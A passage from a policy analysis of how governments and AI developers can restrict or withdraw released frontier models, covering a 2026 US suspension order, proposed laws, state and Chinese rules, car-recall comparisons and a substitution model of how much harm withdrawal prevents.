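The government can also restrict a release without issuing an order. A June executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share advanced models with officials for up to 30 days before release. That month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although Sam Altman complained that the process was not optimal. Such requests are harder to refuse after the Anthropic letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary scheme.

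### Defence and criticism of the order

Kessler defended the order at a hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He denied that it rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. David Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and found it "very concerning" that the models could reach into government and financial systems.

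The best argument for the letter is speed. If a jailbreak could help attackers shut down a hospital, it would make no sense to wait months for a new rule, and the letter got the model removed by the end of the day.

The case against the order is mainly about process. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter, although they review applications for export licences. Several departments would thus have had to review Anthropic's application for a licence, even though one department had issued the order alone. The government has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot check whether the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed.

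Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but the government could answer that suspicion more easily if it had applied a published standard to every developer.

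Others thought the remedy was too blunt. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted way to evaluate these risks and proportionate responses to them. In an open letter, security experts led by Alex Stamos complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

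Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. One solution would let the government keep issuing quick orders by letter, but each order would expire after, say, 14 days unless the government had published its reasons and a judge or independent panel had agreed. The government could still act within hours, and a company would not have to negotiate in private to end a mistaken order.

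### Proposals in Congress

As of October 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). Several proposals would create an explicit power to stop a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. In late November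 the bill was still in committee.

The bill has a large gap because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it might not have triggered the bill. The revenue condition would also exempt a dangerous model in its first months on sale, and Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order arrived.

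Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a serious enough danger. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the danger must be imminent and must threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model.

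A judge would provide the outside check that was missing in June. But requiring imminent harm could delay action too long in the case of a biological weapon, because the dangerous step is giving someone the instructions, which might happen months before an attack. The draft would also regulate the company that wrote it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would also let the government halt deployment of dangerous models. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding some new duties for AI developers, but one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better.

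### What the states can do

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours in California, and a safety incident within 72 hours in New York. Fines can reach $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in New York.

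Neither California's law nor New York's gives an official the power to order a model's withdrawal. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by barring large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law largely follows California's text.

The state laws can still lead to a withdrawal indirectly, because they require companies to do what they promise in their frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to withdraw a model in certain circumstances but kept it on sale, the state could fine the developer. But hardly any frameworks contain such a promise. The laws would do more about released models if they required every framework to state when the company would withdraw one.

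### China's registration and emergency rules

China controls public AI services mainly before they are released. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must first register it and pass a security assessment. The assessment covers matters such as "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability. Article 21 allows regulators to order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. Chinese regulators therefore have more direct power over released services than American states do, although the rules were written mostly to address content.

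Emergency planning is newer. In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guidelines follow the four phases of China's emergency law:

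1. In prevention and preparedness, providers plan and invest before anything goes wrong.
2. In monitoring and early warning, they watch the model's inputs and outputs, automatically where possible.
3. In response and rescue, they act quickly to contain the emergency.
4. In recovery and reconstruction, they review how they responded.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third phase should include suspending or restricting access to a critically dangerous model, both for the public and inside the company. The guidelines do not require this. They also want regulators to make registration conditional on tests for dangerous capabilities and on a safety framework. They write that Chinese rules currently focus on harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes.

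OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular with Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. They could tell organisations under their control to stop using it, even though they could not recall an open-source program from everyone who had it. A government could limit the use of a dangerous open-weight model in the same way.

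### The comparison with car recalls

Car recalls are a useful comparison because governments have decades of experience with them. In the United States, a recall starts when a manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or doesn't meet a federal safety standard. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. NHTSA can order one, but it must first give the manufacturer a chance to respond, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

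A car manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. It must then notify owners and repair the cars for free. Every car has its own identification number, and state registration records show who owns it, so the manufacturer can write to the current owner even if the car has been resold several times.

Many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair. In the mid-2010s, NHTSA estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles went unrepaired each year. The table compares vehicle recalls with the situation for AI models.

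| | Cars in the United States | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety defect or a breach of a federal standard | No agreed standard | No agreed standard |
| Who decides | Usually the manufacturer; NHTSA can order it | Usually the developer; some governments can order it | The developer, or the Commission in the EU, but neither can enforce it on most copies |
| Tracing units | An identification number for each car, plus registration records | The operator controls every access point | Usually no list of copies |
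| Share reached | About three-quarters | Nearly all, if every route is closed | Unknown |
| What the user keeps | The same car, repaired | A weaker model, or nothing | The dangerous model |

A hosted model looks well suited to recall because the developer can reach every user remotely. Car makers have started to carry out some recalls in a similar way. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change their Autopilot system and sent the repair as a software update.

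The comparison with car recalls fails for hosted models because users can't choose when they lose access. The owner of a recalled car can usually keep driving until a repair is convenient, but Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on a Friday night, ready or not. Car owners are also entitled to a free repair, while customers who lose a model may get nothing. A law that copied car recalls for hosted models would therefore need rules on notice, essential users and fallbacks, which matter much less when owners keep the product.

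An incomplete recall achieves less for published weights than for cars. If a manufacturer repairs 750,000 of a million defective cars, it removes roughly three-quarters of the danger, assuming the cars are equally risky. If a developer somehow got people to delete 99% of 100,000 copies of a model, any of the owners of the remaining 1,000 copies could upload it again. Car makers can also trace their cars, because nobody can duplicate a car for free.

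The trigger is also much clearer for cars. Engineers can examine a brake that failed, and NHTSA collects complaints and crash reports from the public. A model can be dangerous without having caused any accident, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June about what the same jailbreak showed. The five-day reporting deadline would be easier to copy. A developer could be required to tell a regulator within five working days of concluding that a released model had crossed a threshold, whatever it then decided to do.

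## Whether withdrawal reduces risk when comparable models remain

When a developer withdraws a dangerous model, its competitors' models usually stay available, and people who were misusing the withdrawn one can switch to any that could do the same harmful task. How much harm the withdrawal prevents depends on how good the best substitute is and how many people switch to it.

### The substitution calculation

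Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone who wants to cause harm, beyond what they could manage without it. Suppose N people misuse a model that gives each of them uplift U, and that harm rises in proportion to uplift. The total harm is N × U. After the developer withdraws the model, a share q of these people switch to the best substitute, which gives uplift S, and the rest give up. The harm falls to N × q × S, so the withdrawal removes the fraction

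1 − qS/U

If U is 10, S is 8 and nine in ten misusers switch (q = 0.9), the withdrawal removes 28% of the harm. The table shows how this fraction shrinks as S approaches U. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Uplift from the substitute (S), with U = 10 | Harm removed if half switch | Harm removed if nine in ten switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 55% |
| 8 | 60% | 28% |
| 9 | 55% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
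| 12 | 40% | −8% |

When a substitute is as good as the withdrawn model, withdrawal stops only the misusers who don't switch. If the substitute helps them more, withdrawal can increase harm by pushing them towards it. They could have chosen it from the start, but some may not have known about it.

U should measure the help misusers get despite the safeguards. A strong hosted model that blocks most dangerous requests may help them less than a weaker open-weight model with no safeguards. In that case, the most serious misusers have probably already switched to the open-weight model, and withdrawing the hosted one does little to reduce risk unless someone has found a jailbreak.

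Harm also doesn't always rise in proportion to uplift. If an attack requires an uplift of at least 9, a substitute that gives 8 isn't enough, and withdrawing the model prevents every such attack. If the attack requires only 5, the substitute is enough, and withdrawal stops only the one person in ten who gives up. How easily a substitute can replace the model therefore depends on the kind of attack.

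### Anthropic's comparison tests

Amazon's jailbreak had drawn a list of software vulnerabilities, and code exploiting one of them, out of Claude Fable 5. On 30 June 2026, the day before the model returned, Anthropic published a test of whether other models could reproduce that output. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

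The exploit was even easier to reproduce. All eight models Anthropic tried could do it, including Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. The others were Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

If these results are right, S was about equal to U for what Amazon had found, and suspending Fable 5 removed almost none of that danger. The replacement Anthropic recommended, Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws.

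However, Anthropic regarded the order as a misunderstanding and had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was harmless. It did not publish its prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. It also did not explain how much help its testers gave the weaker models, which matters because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has pointed to the code that contains it. Anthropic does not claim that the government researchers who tested Fable 5's safeguards repeated the comparison.

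The tests also covered only what Amazon's technique had produced. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a jailbreak had unlocked those abilities in Fable 5, no substitute could have matched them, and suspension would have prevented much more of the harm. Anthropic knew of no such universal jailbreak at the time, though the government may have feared one.

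### How far behind the substitutes are

An open-weight model is often the hardest substitute to remove, since nobody can recall its weights once they are released. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at roughly four to eight months.

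Amodei's more recent estimate is a little longer. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, he wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. He was comparing countries rather than open and closed models, although many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

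These estimates describe general ability. The lag for a particular danger could be shorter, as Kimi K2.7's success with Amazon's vulnerabilities suggests, or longer if the danger depends on an ability that few developers have. They also express the gap in months, while the substitution calculation needs uplift. One way to convert them is to assume that the uplift from the best models doubles every year:

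| Lag behind the withdrawn model | S when U = 10 | Harm removed at first, if nine in ten switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.4 | 24% |
| 6 months | 7.1 | 36% |
| 12 months | 5.0 | 55% |

The benefit then declines because substitutes keep improving while the withdrawn model does not. With a six-month lag, withdrawal would remove 36% of the harm at first and only 10% six months later, averaging about 24% over the period. The lag therefore also roughly limits how long a withdrawal stays useful.

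Measuring U and S is also slow. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much AI helps people with biological work and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model will probably have to guess both U and S.

### What people do when a product disappears

There seems to be no published study of where people go when they lose access to an AI model they were misusing. Research on other products gives some idea of q, the share who switch, but the results vary widely.

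In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to crush and inject. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that OxyContin misuse fell most in the American states where it had been most common, but heroin deaths then rose most in those same states. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) estimated that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the change prevented. Many users were addicted, and heroin was cheap and easy to find, so q was high and S was at least as large as U.

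In 2015, the discussion website Reddit banned two hateful forums. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that more of the forums' users than expected left the site altogether. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

Reddit's users can also move to another website, which is closer to switching AI models. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two Reddit communities that set up their own sites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but users of one, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation.

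A person who asks a chatbot about explosives out of curiosity may give up when the model is withdrawn, as many Reddit users did, but a criminal gang that makes its living from cyberattacks will look for another model. Since the gang would also do far more damage, q should measure the share of harm that moves to other models, not the share of people who switch. If 90 of 100 misusers give up but the ten who switch caused 90% of the harm, q is 0.9.

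### Why withdrawing alone may backfire

One argument against a developer withdrawing a model alone is that users move to less careful suppliers. When someone misuses a hosted model, its developer can log the conversation, close the account or report a crime. If he switches to an open-weight copy on his own computer, no developer is monitoring what he does. A developer that withdraws its model may also lose its best source of information about what attackers are trying to do, which is a good reason to try a narrower restriction first.

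Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments and later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, made the fullest case against acting alone in a post that he describes as his own view. He expects that, in the current political climate, a developer that paused alone to raise the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see the pause as an opportunity and would not pause in return. He also argues that a company with a good chance of winning a race is more credible when it offers a draw.

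Karnofsky also worries about a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could not rule out the risk. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had withdrawn its models then, it could not have given other companies a convincing reason to withdraw theirs.

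Events in the autumn give this view some support. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, after OpenAI had halted some of its training and while Anthropic was delaying its next model.

Karnofsky was writing mainly about pausing development, however, and some of his argument is weaker for withdrawal. Anthropic worries that a developer that pauses while others race ahead will lose its ability to do safety research. A developer that withdraws a released model can keep the model for research and continue to build new ones. It does lose revenue that pays for the research, so the concern still applies, but how much depends on the share of the company's income that comes from that model.

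### Why it may still be worth doing

A withdrawal that works for only six months can still be valuable if people use the time. If a model turns out to be unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, six months may be long enough to repair most of them, so that a substitute with the same ability can do much less damage. The substitution calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the harm from a given uplift stays the same over time.

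Withdrawal also matters more when the model is the strongest available, because the most dangerous attacks are likely to be those that only the best model makes possible. Withdrawing it would also stop competitors from copying its abilities through distillation, which would slow the improvement of substitutes.

Another argument is that if a company promises to withdraw a dangerous model and then decides that its competitors' models make this pointless, outsiders will have little reason to believe its next promise. Anthropic's rewrite of its framework drew a similar complaint. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company, and he called the rewrite a "meaningful breaking of a promise". Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the framework and had warned that it might do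 so if other developers did not make similar commitments, but he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

A company that withdraws a model can also make it easier for governments to act. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require something that developers already do than something nobody does. He concludes that companies should adopt practices that don't slow them down. But if a developer had already withdrawn a model voluntarily, and its customers and business had survived, it would presumably be easier to write a law requiring others to do so.

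The most serious problem with judging a model only against its competitors is that every developer can reason the same way. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, each with an uplift of 10 and 20 misusers, while the best open-weight model gives an uplift of 4. The total harm from the 100 misusers is 100 × 10 = 1,000.

If one developer withdraws its model, 18 of its 20 misusers move to the other four developers' models and the harm falls to 980, a reduction of 2%. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would barely help. If all five withdraw, 90 misusers switch to the open-weight model and the harm falls to 360, a reduction of 64%. Each decision to keep a model can therefore look reasonable, even though the developers could prevent most of the harm by withdrawing together.

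Comparing a model with its competitors is a sensible way to estimate what withdrawing it would achieve, but a poor way to decide how much risk is acceptable. If each company allows itself to match its least careful competitor, one company that cuts corners lowers the standard for everyone.

### Clauses about competitors

Several safety frameworks allow a developer to take its competitors into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

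Critics objected to the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The public announcement is a useful condition because it lets outsiders challenge the decision. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a competitor already offers the same dangerous ability without safeguards, almost any loosening by OpenAI will add little to the overall risk, so the condition is easiest to meet when the risk is already high. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version, and the clause may have changed since.

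Google DeepMind warned in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's threshold requires that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that merely matched a competitor's would not cross it, however dangerous both were.

Appendix A of Anthropic's framework describes three situations in which competitors affect what the company will do. Two of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

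| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
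| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply when it has a clear lead or when every developer is careful. Neither applies when several developers are similarly strong but have uneven safeguards, which seems to be the industry's current situation. If US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up. Evidence about competitors' safeguards is also hard to get. Neither promise would apply to a model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, even if Anthropic were far ahead.

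Karnofsky describes these commitments as a way to signal intentions, and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He argues that a firmer rule could commit Anthropic to a very costly action that nobody thought was a good idea, because a company knows little about its competitors' safeguards and sometimes little about their models.

Anthropic has more demanding disclosure rules. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry's models is high, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. These rules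 make it harder for the company to lower its standard unnoticed, but they don't prevent it from going ahead.

METR's first blog post about the frameworks, published in 2023 and quoted by Karnofsky, already described such an exception. A company could continue despite unacceptable risks from others, but only after exhausting its other options, and it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

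### What withdrawal costs the company

Withdrawal costs a developer more when comparable models remain, because customers can switch to them and some will not return when the model does. If a model earns $1 billion a month, withdrawing it for 18 days loses the developer about $600 million in sales. If 5% of customers then stay with a competitor for a year, the developer loses another $600 million. A fallback model that keeps most customers would reduce both losses.

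When good substitutes exist, the interruption caused by withdrawing a model does less harm to society. A customer who switches to an equally good competitor loses some time, and the developer's lost revenue goes to the competitor. The developer counts all of that revenue as a loss, so it has a stronger reason to keep a dangerous model on sale than the public interest justifies.

Substitutes also raise the evidence a developer needs before withdrawal is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a model that might cause $1 billion of harm, an interruption costing $100 million was justified if the danger was more than 10% likely to be real. That calculation assumed that withdrawal would prevent all the harm. If f is the fraction it prevents, the condition becomes

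p > C / (f × H)

If f is 28%, the threshold rises from 10% to about 36%. If f is 10%, it rises to 100%, and the withdrawal would never be worthwhile on this measure. A well-tested fallback that cut the cost of the interruption to $20 million would lower these thresholds to about 7% and 20%. Preparing a fallback therefore matters even more when competitors sell similar models.

Anthropic's position became more delicate when it listed its shares in November 2026. It had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. The shares rose 5% on the day Amodei published his essay on the six-week delay. That suggests investors did not panic, but one day's price is weak evidence. Delaying a future model is also much easier for investors to accept than withdrawing one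 that customers are paying for.

Keeping a model on sale safely also costs money. OpenAI's new monitoring increases its computing needs by about 20%, according to Constantin, and a competitor without such monitoring could charge less. OpenAI also says that its autumn halt in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

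Even so, both companies accepted some of these costs without being ordered to. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial counterexample, since Amodei called it very substantial and said no safety incident caused it, but it took nothing away from customers.

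### Withdrawing together

If the developers of comparable models withdrew them together, the best remaining substitute would be much weaker. The recent proposals for cooperation are mostly about new models and do not describe how companies would jointly withdraw old ones, but parts of the proposals could apply to that too.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards to solve such collective-action problems and wanted the discussions to cover both open and closed models. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed, as a starting point for shared safety standards, that developers be required to show their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. OpenAI left open who would enforce this and what governments would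 do.

OpenAI also suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not measure specific dangers, so for a joint withdrawal it would be more useful to know which models can carry out the dangerous task.

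InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law, arguing that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. His proposals include independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also wants tighter export controls on chips and stronger measures against distillation, so that the United States keeps enough of a lead over China for its companies to be careful. These measures would keep S low in the substitution calculation, making a joint American withdrawal more effective and longer-lasting.

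The proposals have critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, said they would let the largest companies write rules that keep smaller ones out, according to Freedom Bunker. Representative Greg Casar considers a slowdown insufficient and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The proposals' prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects them to be more willing to pass AI legislation but notes the White House may resist it.

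Without a law requiring it, a joint withdrawal could create legal trouble, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Customers might also suspect the companies of using safety as an excuse to raise prices. A regulator's order that applied the same test to every developer would avoid most of this problem.

A smaller step would be to share the testing and let each company decide for itself. When one developer restricted or withdrew a model because of a jailbreak, the others would try the same technique on their own models within a week, and a government testing centre would check and publish the results. Anthropic has already shown that a company can run such tests on its competitors' models. In June, the results would have shown the government whether only one model was faulty or eight others could do the same thing. Testing would not, however,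 have removed Kimi K2.7 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.
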